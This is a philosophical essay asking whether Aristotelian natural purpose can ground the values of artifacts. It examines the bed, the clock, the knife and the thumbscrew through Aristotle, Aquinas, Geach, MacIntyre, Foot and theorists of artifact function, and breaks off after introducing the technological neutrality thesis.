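# Can Natural Purpose Ground the Values of Artifacts and Artificial Systems?

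## Ends, natures and functions

Teleology explains things by their ends. An end (in Greek, *telos*) is what a thing exists, develops or acts for. In the tradition from Aristotle (fourth century BC) to Thomas Aquinas (thirteenth century AD), teleology also supports a theory of value. A living thing has a nature, its nature sets an end, and that end determines what is good for it. Artifacts (anything people make or set up, from tools to institutions and AI systems) also seem to be for something. Whether the same reasoning can give them values depends on what Aristotle meant by an end and a nature, and on how he reasoned from these to the human good.

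### Four causes and one statue

Aristotle held that to know a thing, we must grasp why it is as it is. In *Physics*, he sorts answers to the question "why?" into four kinds. Translators call them "causes", though "explanations" is closer to what he meant in modern terms. *Aristotle on Causality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a bronze statue, which has all four.

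The bronze is the material cause. It is what the statue is made of and what changes when the caster melts and pours it. The shape is the formal cause, which makes the thing what it is. The efficient cause is the source of the change. Aristotle identifies this source as the art of bronze-casting rather than the artist, because her knowledge explains the statue and unrelated facts about her, such as being someone's sister, do not. The final cause is the end. The artist makes a model, prepares a mould and pours the metal, all for the sake of the statue.

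Aristotle deliberately leaves the artist's beliefs and desires out of this account of the end, since he wants to find ends in plants and teeth without attributing minds to them. He remarks that art does not deliberate, and that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, ships would come about by nature. The statue is the end of the casting, but the example leaves open what the statue itself is for. A city may want it to honour a general, and a thief may want it for the metal. The end of making an artifact is different from the end of the artifact itself, though the two are easy to confuse.

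### What an end is, and what a nature is

For Aristotle, a last stage counts as an end only if it is also best, so he makes fun of a poet who called death the end for which a man was born. A process can therefore fall short of its end. Aristotle treats deformed offspring as failures of this kind, like a grammarian's slip in writing or a doctor's wrong dose. An end is a purpose if it both explains why a thing is there and sets a standard the thing can fail to meet.

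Aristotle considers a strong objection to the view that things in nature have ends. Rain falls because vapour cools, not to make the corn grow. Perhaps front teeth come up sharp and molars broad by the same kind of necessity, and the animals that happened to get a useful set survived while the others perished. He replies that coincidences do not recur, whereas teeth come up this way always or nearly always, so they must come up for an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an argument to the best explanation rather than a proof, which seems right. But natural selection explains the regular fit between teeth and food without either coincidence or an aim, so regularity alone no longer supports Aristotle's conclusion. Modern theories of function start from there and disagree about what makes it true that molars are for grinding.

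A nature, for Aristotle, is a source of change and rest that belongs to a thing in itself and not by accident. Animals, plants and simple bodies such as earth and fire have natures, but a bed, considered as a bed, does not. The words "not by accident" exclude cases like the doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is inside the patient, but only because he happens to be a doctor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Natural Philosophy*, a full explanation of one body heating another has to cite a power to heat in the first and a capacity to become hot in the second, but when a thing changes by nature, its nature is enough to explain the change, provided the circumstances are right and nothing interferes.

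For Aristotle, the mature form of a growing thing is both its nature (what it is) and its end (what its growth is for). An olive stone's end, for example, is to become a mature olive tree. This kind of end is intrinsic, meaning that the thing has it because of what it is, regardless of what anyone wants from it. An imposed end is one that makers or users give to a thing.

### From the bridle to the human good

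Human actions also have ends, which form chains. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle begins with bridle-making, which serves riding. Riding, like every other military action, serves generalship, whose end is victory. Generalship falls under politics, the art that decides which other arts a city should have and who should learn them. Each higher end is worth more than the one below it, because people pursue the lower for the sake of the higher.

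Aristotle thinks the chain of ends has to stop. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain". Someone who wants a bridle only to ride, wants to ride only to win, and so on without limit, has not found a reason to want the bridle. The ultimate end is the one people seek for itself, and they seek all the others for its sake.

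Even if every chain stops somewhere, this argument does not show that they all stop at the same place. A person might want music for its own sake and friendship for its own sake, and neither for anything else. One English edition of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* points out a similar gap in the book's opening lines, since every art and action could aim at some good without there being one good at which all things aim. Aristotle is more careful than his reputation suggests. He writes "if" there is such an end, and he later allows that there may be several final ends, in which case he is looking for the most final of them.

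Aristotle ranks ends by whether people choose them for their own sake. People choose wealth and instruments, such as flutes, only for the sake of something else. They choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for themselves, but also because they expect these to make them happy. They never choose happiness for the sake of anything further, and it is self-sufficient, in that by itself it makes a life desirable and lacking in nothing. The Greek word, *eudaimonia*, refers to a life that goes well as a whole more than to a feeling, which is why many philosophers prefer the translation "flourishing". Artifacts, however excellent, are therefore at the bottom of the ranking.

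Aristotle admits that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude, and he gives it content through the idea of a function (*ergon*, a thing's characteristic work). A thing that has a function does well by performing it well. Any lyre-player's function is to play the lyre, and a good one plays it well. Carpenters and tanners have functions, as do eyes, hands and feet, and Aristotle suggests that human beings have one too. He looks for it in what is peculiar to humans, so he sets aside nutrition and growth, which plants share, and then perception, which horses and oxen share. What remains is the active life of the part of the soul that has reason. If that is the human function, the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue over a complete life, since a short time is not enough to make a person happy.

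This argument has two weak steps. The first is from carpenters and feet to human beings. A carpenter has taken up a trade and a foot serves a body, but a human being as such has done neither, and Aristotle puts this crucial step as a rhetorical question. The second is from being good of a kind to benefiting. A lyre-player may play superbly and wreck his health by it, so being a good lyre-player doesn't settle whether playing is good for him. His excellence is a good of its kind, which means goodness by the standard of a kind. A thing has a good of its own when it can benefit or be harmed, apart from anyone else's interests. Aristotle believes that the two coincide for human beings, because the excellent human life is also the happy one, but nothing so far suggests that they coincide for a flute.

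In *Man's Ultimate End*, the question that opens the second part of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas extends the scheme to everything that acts. Rational creatures direct themselves to their ends, while things without reason go to theirs as an arrow goes to the archer's target. All people share an ultimate end in the sense that they all want their own complete fulfilment, though some look for it in riches and others in pleasure. He holds that the ultimate end of all things is God, and that only rational creatures attain it by knowing and loving him.

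### The step from fact to value

Stripped of the particular examples, the reasoning that would give a thing values from its end runs as follows.

1. This thing is of kind K.
2. Things of kind K have end E.
3. A good K achieves E.
4. So E supplies the thing's values, that is, the standards for what it should be or do.

In Aristotle's central case, K is "human being" and E is rational activity in accordance with virtue. For a bridle, E is presumably the control of a horse. The claims about kind and end look like statements of fact. The third line introduces "good" and the fourth introduces "should", and somewhere along the way the argument moves from fact to value.

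The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume objected to moving from facts to values in this way. He observed that writers on morality start by stating what is the case and then, without warning, begin to state what ought to be. "Ought" expresses a new relation, he argued, so anyone who derives it from facts must explain how the derivation works. He also gave the example of an oak sapling that outgrows its parent tree and kills it. All the relations found in a child's murder of a parent hold here too, yet nobody finds the sapling guilty. Hume concluded that guilt cannot consist in those relations, and he traced it to the disapproval people feel when they contemplate the act.

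The objection to the numbered argument is that someone could accept that things of kind K have end E and still ask why anything ought to achieve it. A defender of Aristotle can answer that the claim about ends already involves value. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an end helps explain an animal's parts as something good for the animal, which either needs it to survive or is better off with it. Aristotle also includes that it is better so among the ways of answering "why?", and adds that he means better with reference to the nature of the thing in question. A description of molars that leaves out the grinding of food describes them only as hard lumps in a jaw. On this view, "good" is already part of the description of living things and does not depend on a spectator's feelings.

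The reply is strong if one grants that teeth are for something, but it does not establish an "ought", as Hume's own example of the oak shows. Light is good for the old tree, and the sapling's shade is bad for it. Both statements are true and contain a value word, but a forester who accepts them may still have no reason to cut the sapling down. The gap between "good for" and "ought" is smaller in the human case, because the person whose good is at issue is usually also the one deciding what to do.

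A further limit, which matters more for artifacts, is that the reply concerns living things. Aristotle says that a saw must be made of iron *if* it is to do the work of sawing. The necessity rests on a hypothesis, which people supply because they have wood to cut. A saw can be good, but the value in that description seems to come from those people.

### Whose end?

An artifact might therefore get its values from an intrinsic end of its own or from the human end it serves. Both ideas can be drawn from Aristotle. In the *Physics*, he says that people use everything as if it were there for their sake, and he notes in passing that "that for the sake of which" has two senses. Most commentators take these to be the aim of a thing and its beneficiary. Jessica Gelber, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, instead proposes the relation of a thing to the objective it is directed at achieving,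 and the relation of an instrument to its user. Her version suits tools especially well, and Aristotle's own example is a ship's helm. The helmsman knows what form a helm should have and prescribes it, setting the standard for the maker, who knows which wood to use and how to work it.

The two routes support different conclusions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A helm that steers well serves sailors, but this does not show that anything can go well or badly for the helm itself. A weed in a cornfield may flourish by the standard of its own nature and still be a nuisance by every human standard. The route through human ends also requires looking beyond the immediate user. A bridle that suits a cavalryman is a good bridle, but the worth of his riding depends on the worth of the war, which ultimately depends on the human good. An artifact can therefore satisfy its user and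 still fail to serve the human good.

How far the argument gets with any particular thing turns on four questions:

1. Does the thing have an end?
2. Whose end is it?
3. Can a decision change it?
4. Does it give anyone a reason to act?

The answers can vary independently. A bridle has the rider's end, which gives a reason to riders and to those who make bridles for them. People could change that end by deciding to use bridles only as wall decorations. If Aristotle is right, an oak has an end of its own that no decision alters. Given Hume's example, the hardest question to answer about the oak is the fourth, whether its end gives anyone a reason to do anything.

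## Whether Aristotle's planted bed has a nature

The difference between the oak's end and the bridle's depends on natures, and Aristotle explains what a nature is by comparing living things with a bed. He also answers the sophist Antiphon, who imagined planting the bed to see what would come up.

### A bed as a bed

Aristotle starts *Physics, Book II* by separating things that exist by nature from things that exist through other causes. The motion that comes from a thing's nature includes growing, shrinking and changing in quality as well as moving from place to place. A bed or a coat, considered as a product of art, has "no innate impulse to change". But a bed is also made of wood or stone, and to that extent it does have such an impulse. If someone pushes it off a balcony, it falls as any heavy body would.

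The source of change must also belong to a thing in itself and not by accident, since an artifact could otherwise have a nature. As Losonsky (1990) points out in *The Nature of Artifacts*, a wooden bed can rot or burn, and the source of that change is partly inside the bed. Aristotle answers that the bed rots because it happens to be wooden, not because it is a bed. A table of the same wood rots in the same damp while an iron bed does not, which supports his answer. The same condition excludes the doctor who cures himself, but it is not needed to exclude most products of art, such as houses, because their makers are outside them.

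Aristotle thinks it obvious that many things have a nature, so he does not try to prove it. He compares people who want a proof to a man blind from birth who reasons about colours. Waterlow (1978), in *Nature, Change and Agency in Aristotle's Physics*, observes that Aristotle also takes the division between natural and artificial products from common sense, without asking whether animals might be the handiwork of a god, as in Plato. His definition therefore states what it would take for an artifact to have a nature, but his claim that none does rests largely on examples such as the bed, which is an easy case because beds do so little.

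### What Antiphon concludes, and why Aristotle disagrees

Antiphon argued in the fifth century BC that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood acquired the power to send up a shoot, wood would come up and not a bed. He concluded that the wood is the bed's real nature and that the carpenter's arrangement of it is incidental. On this argument, a thing's nature is what persists through change and reproduces itself. The arrangement does neither, but the wood was there before the carpenter began, remains throughout the work, and is what a bed would produce if it produced anything.

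Interpreters differ over what the experiment is meant to show. Mouzala (2019), in *Simplicius on the principal meaning of physis in Aristotle's Physics II. 1–3*, reports that the sixth-century commentator Simplicius explains it through convention. He says the bed has its shape only by the custom of craftsmen, so the shape comes and goes while the matter persists. Mouzala herself thinks the point is about life, and that a thing's nature is whatever in it germinates and decays, which in a buried bed is the wood.

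Aristotle saw that the argument can also be applied to wood itself. If bronze is related to water as a statue is to bronze, then water is the nature of bronze, and by the same reasoning earth is the nature of wood and bone. Thinkers who accepted this reasoning posited one or a few eternal elements and treated everything else as passing states of them. If an oak is only a passing state of earth, it has no more of a nature than a bed has, and its being an oak implies nothing about what is good for it.

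Aristotle replies that a thing's form, the shape or organisation given in its definition, is its nature more than its matter is. In his best argument, he uses Antiphon's test against him. If a bed's shape is not its nature because beds do not come from beds, then the human form is human nature because human beings do come from human beings.

He also argues from how people speak. Nobody calls a pile of planks a work of art because it could become a bed, and what is only potentially flesh does not yet have the nature of flesh. This argument is less convincing, since it supports the form of a bed as much as the form of flesh. He also relies on the link in Greek between the words for "nature" and "growth". Doctoring starts from the art of medicine and leads to health, whereas growth leads to the nature it is named after. A thing grows into its form, so its form is its nature.

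The experiment favours Aristotle more than Antiphon supposed, because a shoot of wood comes up rather than a heap of earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, matter can act as a thing's nature only through features that the matter's own form gives it. Simplicius likewise noted that wood and bronze already have forms, and lack form only in relation to the bed or the statue. The planted bed therefore has two forms, that of wood and that of a bed, and the form of wood determines what grows.

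Waterlow thinks this part of the *Physics* leaves the more serious opponents unanswered. Aristotle argues against people who identify a thing's nature with its immediate material, but not against those who hold that the elements are the only substance. The second group can accept that human beings come from human beings and add that both parent and child are arrangements of earth and water.

Antiphon and Aristotle agree at least that a bed has no nature as a bed, though its wood does. The wood's nature doesn't help us judge beds, and may even conflict with what people want from them. A willow bed that sprouted leaves, for example, would be a bad bed even though the willow was doing well.

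### If shipbuilding were in the wood

Aristotle takes on the more serious opponent later in the same book, where he compares nature with craft. An obvious objection is that craftsmen deliberate and nature does not. Aristotle replies that it is absurd to deny a purpose merely because nobody sees the agent deliberating, and his remark about shipbuilding in the wood is part of this reply.

1. Craft acts for ends.
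2. It can do so without deliberating.
3. Craft differs from nature in that its source of change is outside the thing that changes.
4. Moving the source inside would not remove the end.
5. So nature can act for ends without deliberating.

Aristotle puts the second step more strongly, saying that art does not deliberate. Coope (2021), in *Aristotle on nature, deliberation, and purposiveness*, calls this puzzling because some crafts clearly involve deliberation. A doctor with a difficult patient weighs one treatment against another. One defense of Aristotle is that deliberation fills gaps in a skill. A good speller puts the letters in the right order for the sake of the word without considering each one. A shipwright lays the keel before the planks because a ship requires it, and he would do so for the same reason if he worked from habit.

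The comparison between nature and craft may create a bigger problem than it solves. Waterlow, who later published as Sarah Broadie, raised this concern in 1987. She argued that in the *Physics* Aristotle can avoid putting a mind in nature only by removing psychology from craft as well, and that what remains is hardly recognisable as craft. *Unseating the Craftsman* (2023) disputes this and defends Aristotle's decision to leave psychology out. The example of the shipwright suggests that Aristotle was partly right, since the requirements of ships explain the order of the work better than the shipwright's thoughts do. But someone still has to want a ship, and those requirements don't explain why anyone does.

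Even if the comparison is sound, it shows only that nature could act for ends. Waterlow finds a firmer basis for Aristotle's teleology in his physics. Aristotle thought each element has its own natural movement, so that earth goes down and fire goes up. If the elements could contribute only these movements, no mechanical or chemical combination of them would explain how an organism develops, and the organism would need a nature of its own. The reasoning is good, but the physics is false, so anyone who believes in natural ends today needs another argument for them.

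The comparison helps even less with artifacts. The art of shipbuilding is not in the wood, so ships do not come about by nature. Aristotle makes the same point with the doctor who treats himself. He seems at first to contradict himself, because he earlier used this doctor to show what a nature is not and now calls him the best illustration of nature. The doctor resembles nature because the source of the change and the thing that changes are in one body, but he differs from it because they are together only by accident. In an oak the two belong together, whereas the source of a ship's change is outside the ship.

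### Substantial and accidental forms

Commenting on Aristotle's remark about shipbuilding, Aquinas describes nature as a divine art within things, as if a shipbuilder could give timbers the power to move themselves into the form of a ship. On this view an oak, like a bed, owes its end to a maker, which raises the question of why the oak's end is any more its own than the bed's.

His answer depends on distinguishing substantial forms from accidental ones. A substantial form makes something exist as the kind of thing it is, while an accidental form modifies something that already exists, as when a wall becomes white. Craftsmen begin with materials that nature has already made into something, so the forms they add are accidental. If someone breaks up a bed, the wood is still wood, but when an oak dies, no oak is left, even if a trunk stands for years.

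God gives the oak its end in making it an oak, rather than imposing it on something that already existed. A carpenter who makes a bed imposes an end on wood that already has a nature, so calling the bed good means that the wood is arranged well for people who want to sleep.

Most scholars find a similar view in Aristotle, that artifacts either have no forms or have forms that are accidental properties of a piece of matter. Papandreou (2023), in the *Conclusions* to *Aristotle's Ontology of Artefacts*, argues instead that Aristotle gave artifacts substantial forms. Her main evidence, as the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Aristotle's ontology of artefacts* (2024) explains, is that Aristotle describes artifacts as coming to be without qualification. When a builder finishes a house, a new thing exists, whereas Socrates, when he turns pale, only comes to be pale. Using a rock as a paperweight also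 creates no new thing.

Papandreou nevertheless denies that artifacts are substances, which for Aristotle are the things that exist in the fullest sense. She argues that their parts are too independent. The handle and wall of a porcelain mug are pieces of porcelain whether or not they belong to a mug, but an animal's parts depend on the animal for their identity. The Bryn Mawr reviewer asks why this test should decide the matter when Aristotle might also have used another, whether a thing exists without depending on other things. The objection leaves a gap in her explanation but does little to raise the status of artifacts, because they depend on their makers.

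Aquinas's and Papandreou's accounts both need a boundary between artifacts and living things that people have altered. Papandreou counts the domestic olive as natural because it has an inner principle governing its behaviour, whatever growers have done to it. Organisms that engineers design are a harder case.

### A clock without a dial

Suppose a smith makes a tower clock to ring the hours of prayer at a monastery. It has a bell but no dial. A hanging weight turns a wheel, and a catch called the escapement lets the wheel advance only one tooth at a time, so the weight falls in regular steps rather than continuously. Years later, people in the surrounding town begin to set their working day by the bell.

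The clock is a harder case for Aristotle than the bed because it has a characteristic motion. Its iron rusts because it is iron, but its regular ticking depends on how the parts fit together, and the same iron in a heap would not tick. By the test applied to the rotting bed, the clock seems to tick because it is a clock. A follower of Aristotle could reply that someone has to raise the weight, but Waterlow notes that for Aristotle no natural change is entirely independent of external conditions. An ox, for example, has to eat. A better reply is that the weight falls because it is heavy and the wheels only regulate the fall, although this concedes that the regularity is the clock's own. The clearest reason to deny the clock a nature is that it does not make, grow or repair itself, which is roughly the distinction Kant later drew between a watch and a tree.

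Losonsky argues that artifacts do have natures, and he draws on traffic science, urban geography and the history and technology of clocks. Some philosophers leave artifacts out of their account of what exists, and one reason given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* is that there is no science of artifacts. The fields Losonsky draws on count against that reason. Clockmakers, for example, have discovered things that nobody decided. A mainspring pulls harder when fully wound than when nearly run down, and some clocks compensate with a fusee, a cone-shaped pulley that evens out the force.

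Losonsky also notes that Japan adopted hours of equal length when the mechanical clock was introduced, after 1866. If the clock helped cause that change, then clocks changed the purpose by which people judge them, which we would not expect a mere instrument to do.

Suppose a clock has a nature in the sense of a structure that explains how it behaves. This still does not give it values, because a slow clock's structure explains its slowness as well as an accurate clock's structure explains its accuracy. The slow clock is a bad one only because clocks are for telling the time, and having an inner structure does not give them that purpose.

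Papandreou's reading of Aristotle comes closer to giving artifacts a standard of their own. She takes an artifact's form to be primarily the principle that organises its parts, but the form can also be described as a function, such as sheltering in the case of a house. The monastery clock's function would then really be in the clock, and the smith would have had that same function in mind. A clock that rings late would therefore fail by a standard that belongs to it.

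But the failure would not harm the clock. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, Papandreou regards the form in an artifact as inert, with no power to bring anything about. Nothing in a slow clock tends towards the right time, whereas an injured oak grows new bark over its wound. She also allows an artifact to stop existing when people take it apart and to exist again when they reassemble the same pieces. On that account, the monks could take the clock apart every spring to clean it, ending its existence each time, without harming it, whereas an ox would die if it were taken apart.

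### Whether the maker decides

The contemporary metaphysicians Amie Thomasson and Lynne Rudder Baker start from the smith's intentions. For Thomasson, a thing is a clock only if it results from a largely successful intention to make a clock. The maker must have a substantive idea of what clocks are, one that largely matches earlier makers' idea, and must give the object the features this idea requires. An inventor has no earlier makers to match, so her own idea determines which features are required, and she cannot be massively mistaken about what she has made.

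For Thomasson, these features can include norms for treating a thing as well as functions. People are expected to rinse and reuse a sponge, for example, but to throw away a paper towel. Similarly, the monastery clock might be something that someone ought to wind every evening, but that norm applies to the monks rather than to the clock.

Baker's view covers practical artifacts but not works of art. Each practical artifact essentially has a proper function, which is the use its designers or makers intended. Koslicki (2018) explains in *Artifacts* that, for Baker, a failure to perform this function is a malfunction only if the function is physically possible and a competent user is operating the artifact in the intended conditions. A clock with a broken tooth malfunctions, but a clock that stops because nobody raised its weight does not, and neither does a car that has run out of petrol. A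 clock meant to run for ever without any source of power cannot malfunction, because its intended function is physically impossible.

This gives the monastery clock a precise standard, but the smith sets it. If he built the clock to ring for prayer, that is what it is for. A townsman who complains that it rings at the wrong times for the working day has misunderstood what it is, even if nobody has used it for prayer in three centuries.

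Koslicki thinks this gives makers too much authority. She asks us to suppose that Alexander Graham Bell intended the telephone as an aid for people with poor hearing, and that later users used it to talk over long distances. If the maker's intention determines what an artifact is, every telephone is really a hearing aid. She considers three ways to avoid this conclusion.

- One could describe Bell's intention more vaguely, as an intention to turn sound into electronic signals, but this replaces the intention he had in the example with a different one.
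- One could add the users' function to his, but then ordinary hearing aids would also count as telephones.
- One could let the users decide, but then an invention that nobody has taken up would have no function, and there would be no rule for settling conflicts between users and makers.

She also objects that theories based on intentions make artifacts too easy to create. These theories allow someone to make a bench by selecting a piece of driftwood without altering it. They also allow a broken thing to belong to its kind. Together, these claims suggest that someone could create a broken thermometer by pointing at a pen and deciding that it is a thermometer. Papandreou's account of Aristotle avoids this result because it holds that a new artifact requires a change in the matter itself.

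Unplanned paths are a problem for the view that an artifact's values come from its maker. People who walk the same way from a kitchen to a vegetable garden may wear a path without meaning to. The path can still be good or bad as a path, depending on whether it is dry, short and wide enough for a barrow. That standard comes from what walkers need, not from anyone's intention to make a path.

Koslicki concludes that inventors can be mistaken about how best to use their inventions, and that the question is partly settled by experience, so later users may know more. She does not offer a complete theory of artifacts to replace the ones she criticises, but her view fits the tower clock. The townspeople may discover that the clock is better at regulating work than prayer, and the smith cannot overrule them by citing his original intention.

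What they discover still depends on what people want. Koslicki points out, for example, that engineers can investigate which metal is best for a screwdriver's shaft only after taking it as fixed that people use screwdrivers to turn screws. If the bell rings ten minutes late, monks who miss their prayers and labourers who lose their wages have a reason to climb the tower and adjust the clock. If the monastery closes and the town empties, the clock will still be slow, but nobody will have a reason to correct it.

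## What makes a knife good and whether a sea dike has values

A knife that will not cut is a bad knife, even if its owner is fond of it. This judgment seems to depend on two facts, what knives are for and what this knife does, and not on anyone's preferences. This is the strongest case for deriving values from functions. If it succeeds, it closes the gap Hume saw between facts and values, at least for knives.

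### Good knives and big fleas

The philosopher Peter Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, traces such judgments to the logic of the word "good". A red book is both red and a book, but a big flea is big only for a flea. Geach calls adjectives like "red" predicative and those like "big" attributive, and he argues that "good" is always attributive. Suppose someone sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by pooling separate reports, because they have no standard to judge it by until they know what it is.

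On this view, a thing can only be good as a particular kind of thing, such as a knife or a stomach, and the noun sets the standard. Geach's opponents objected that "good" would then mean something different with every noun, since knives and stomachs need different features. Geach replied that "the square of" has the same meaning for every number, even though squaring 2 doubles it and squaring 3 triples it. In the same way, "good" can have one meaning and still pick out sharpness in knives and sound digestion in stomachs.

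These opponents were moral philosophers at Oxford, most prominently R. M. Hare. He separated the meaning of "good" from the criteria for applying it. He held that anyone who sincerely makes an evaluative judgment accepts an imperative, as Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism* explains. For a knife, the imperative would be roughly "choose this one". Sharpness is a criterion for calling a knife good, not part of what "good" means. Someone who commends a knife for being sharp has made what R. M. Hare called a decision of principle, so the fact that a knife is blunt never by itself implies that it is bad.

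Geach replied that people often call things good without recommending them. Someone who speaks of a good burglar is not commending him, and a person who cares nothing for cricket can still know which pitches suit a batsman. In his published answer, Hare accepted that some words are functional, meaning that nobody fully understands them without knowing what the things they name are for. He also accepted that this knowledge provides some of the criteria for calling those things good. But he denied that "man" is a functional word. Geach needed his account to cover people as well as knives, because he hoped to explain good and bad human actions in the same way.

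Geach seems to be right about knives. A pacifist and a soldier can agree on which of two bayonets is better, but this gives the pacifist no reason to pick up the better one. Geach accepts this, saying that calling something a good A does not influence a choice unless the person choosing happens to want an A.

### Watches, farmers and sea-captains

Alasdair MacIntyre makes the bolder claim in *After Virtue* (1981) that an "ought" can sometimes follow from an "is". His argument, which *MacIntyre on the Is-Ought Problem* (2015) reproduces at length, begins with an example from the logician A. N. Prior. The premise "He is a sea-captain" entails that he ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do. The inference is valid but proves little, because it also works for a poisoner, and what a poisoner ought to do may be to turn himself in.

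MacIntyre's own examples have more content. If a watch keeps time badly and is too heavy to carry comfortably, it is a bad watch. If a farmer gets the best yields in the district, has the most effective programme of soil renewal and wins all the first prizes with his dairy herd, he is a good farmer. MacIntyre calls "watch" and "farmer" functional concepts because we define them by the purpose we expect a watch or farmer to serve. The criteria for being a watch and for being a good watch are therefore connected, and he holds that both are factual. Any rule against deriving values from facts would have to exempt arguments that use such concepts.

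Vallicella, in *After MacIntyre*, accuses MacIntyre of sleight of hand. He argues that if accuracy were part of the definition of a watch, an inaccurate watch would not be a watch, and nobody could repair one. But a definition can mention what watches are for without requiring every watch to succeed. The dictionary definition that Vallicella prefers, a portable timepiece designed for wearing or carrying, also mentions a purpose. His other charge is harder to answer. If the concept of a watch already contains a standard, the argument never started from pure facts. Vallicella admits that he may be begging the question against Aristotle, who did not separate facts from values so sharply, and he leaves the dispute unresolved.

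For artifacts, at least, we can get past the standoff. People make watches to tell the time, and this watch runs slow. These two facts entail that the watch does badly what people make watches to do. If "bad watch" means only that, MacIntyre's inference is valid, but its conclusion contains no "ought". As with the monastery clock, any reason to correct the watch has to come from people.

MacIntyre argues that in the classical tradition "man," like "watch," was a functional concept, because to be a man was to fill a set of roles, such as citizen, soldier and member of a family. In his view, moral arguments became vulnerable to Hume's objection only when people began to think of the individual as existing before any role. According to an essay on MacIntyre in The New York Review of Books, philosophers as different as Hume, G. E. Moore and Hare shared this modern assumption, and all ruled out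 a functional account of human beings.

MacIntyre may be right about the history, but roles have the same weakness as trades. A slave-trader's role has a point and purpose, and he can fill it excellently. To exclude him, MacIntyre needs a standard for judging roles as well as the people who fill them.

### Wolves, mayflies and pink fur

Philippa Foot, another British philosopher, looked for such a standard in the way a species lives. In her early work she had argued against Hare that people cannot just decide what makes something good. Clasping one's hands three times an hour, for example, does not become a good action because someone adopts it as a principle. Rind notes in *What Is an Attributive Adjective?* that Foot takes up Geach's attributive adjective in the opening pages of *Natural Goodness* (2001). Foot combines it with an account of living things from the American philosopher Michael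 Thompson.

Thompson draws attention to sentences such as "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying". This sentence describes how mayflies live, even though most die before they can breed, and it gives a standard by which an individual mayfly can be defective. Foot adds that a feature sets such a standard only if it matters to the life of the species. Blue tits have a blue patch on the head, but if the patch plays no part in how they feed, survive or reproduce, a bird without one is not defective. An owl that cannot see in the dark is defective, because owls hunt at night.

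Foot argues that judgments of human conduct have the same structure. Wolves hunt in packs, so there is something wrong with a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt. Human beings depend on one another to keep promises and to help, so there is something wrong with a person who cannot be relied on to do either.

Neither Foot nor Thompson treats knives in this way. Foot distinguishes natural goodness, which depends on how a living thing relates to the life of its species, from secondary goodness, which a thing has because it suits someone else. A horse that carries riders comfortably has secondary goodness, and people usually judge artifacts by the need or interest they serve.

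Thompson supports the separation with an example in which God creates a species in order to have plenty of pink fur along the Monongahela River. This purpose would not be part of a description of how the animals live. If the fur kept them warm, then in their lives it would be for warmth, whatever God wanted. The example also bears on organisms that engineers design. A knife has no life to describe in this way, so its sharpness is good only for what people want from it.

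Foot's extension to human conduct faces an objection from John McDowell, who imagined a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf could agree that wolves hunt together and still ask why it should join in, when it could eat without the effort. Foot replies that reasoning well is part of being a good human being, so nobody can reason from outside human goodness. But this answers a person who asks the same question only if facts about human life determine what good reasoning is, which is what that person doubts.

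### A good thumbscrew

Suppose a collector owns an old thumbscrew. The screw turns smoothly, holds its setting and causes severe pain without killing anyone. It is a good thumbscrew, and one with a stripped thread would be bad. But its being good gives nobody a reason to use it or make another. A museum may want to preserve it as evidence of what courts once did, but a broken one might serve as well. If anything, its quality is a reason to destroy it, since a bad thumbscrew does less harm.

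Pigden raises a similar case against Geach in *Geach on 'Good'*. A nuclear missile may be very good as a missile and also, Pigden says, "evil in the highest degree". He concludes that "bad" is sometimes predicative after all. A defender of Geach might reply that the missile is bad by the standard of some other noun, such as "artifact". Pigden answers that "artifact" is either too empty to supply a standard or brings in a standard of efficiency, by which the missile is good.

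Geach could instead say that building or firing the missile is a bad human act. He and Pigden would still disagree about grammar, but neither has to claim that the evil follows from the purpose of missiles.

A torturer, unlike the collector, has a use for a good thumbscrew, but whether that gives him a reason to want one depends on the further ends it serves. In Aristotle's ordering of ends, which runs from the bridle up to the human good, the thumbscrew serves confession, and confession serves conviction. Conviction is supposed to serve justice, and justice the good life of the citizens. If torture damages that life, the lower ends lose their point, however well each serves the next. Politics, as the highest of the arts, could then rule out making thumbscrews.

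The ordering does not by itself show that torture is contrary to the human good. In his *Rhetoric*, Aristotle lists statements under torture among the kinds of court evidence and gives speakers arguments for and against trusting them. One argument is that people under torture are as ready to lie as to tell the truth, which challenges the reliability of the evidence but does not condemn the cruelty. To condemn the thumbscrew, a follower of Aristotle needs an account of what a good human life contains, and the ordering only indicates where to look for that account.

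Geach relies on the same ordering when he explains why good action should matter to everyone. He cites Aristotle's remark that acting well is a person's aim without qualification, whereas other aims are relative or belong to particular people. Everyone has to choose how to act, while only some people want a knife, so Geach thinks calling an action good or bad bears on everyone's choices. He adds that a good chess move need not be a good human act, even though moving a chess piece is a human act.

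This argument shifts from wanting to choosing. Geach says that people who *want* a knife or a horse normally choose one they think good, but when he turns to actions, he relies only on the fact that people *choose* them. A conscript who has to choose a rifle but doesn't want to shoot anyone may take one that jams. For the argument to work, Geach would have to show that everyone wants to act well by the standard he has in mind.

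If the appeal to the human good succeeds, it accounts for good tools as well as terrible ones. A knife is worth sharpening because people need to eat or a surgeon needs to operate. Its function determines how the cutler should make it, but the reason to make it is that it improves people's lives. The value that seemed to belong to the knife therefore comes from the human good.

### Looking for values in a bridge

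Joseph Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, defends the neutrality thesis, that technological artifacts neither have nor contain values, and have none embedded in them. *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?* (Peterson and Spahn 2010) takes a slightly weaker position, that artifacts are neutral tools with at most instrumental value. Heyndels notes that explicit defences of neutrality are hard to find, though the idea is familiar from the slogan in Pitt's title. Both philosophers and popes have rejected the neutrality thesis.

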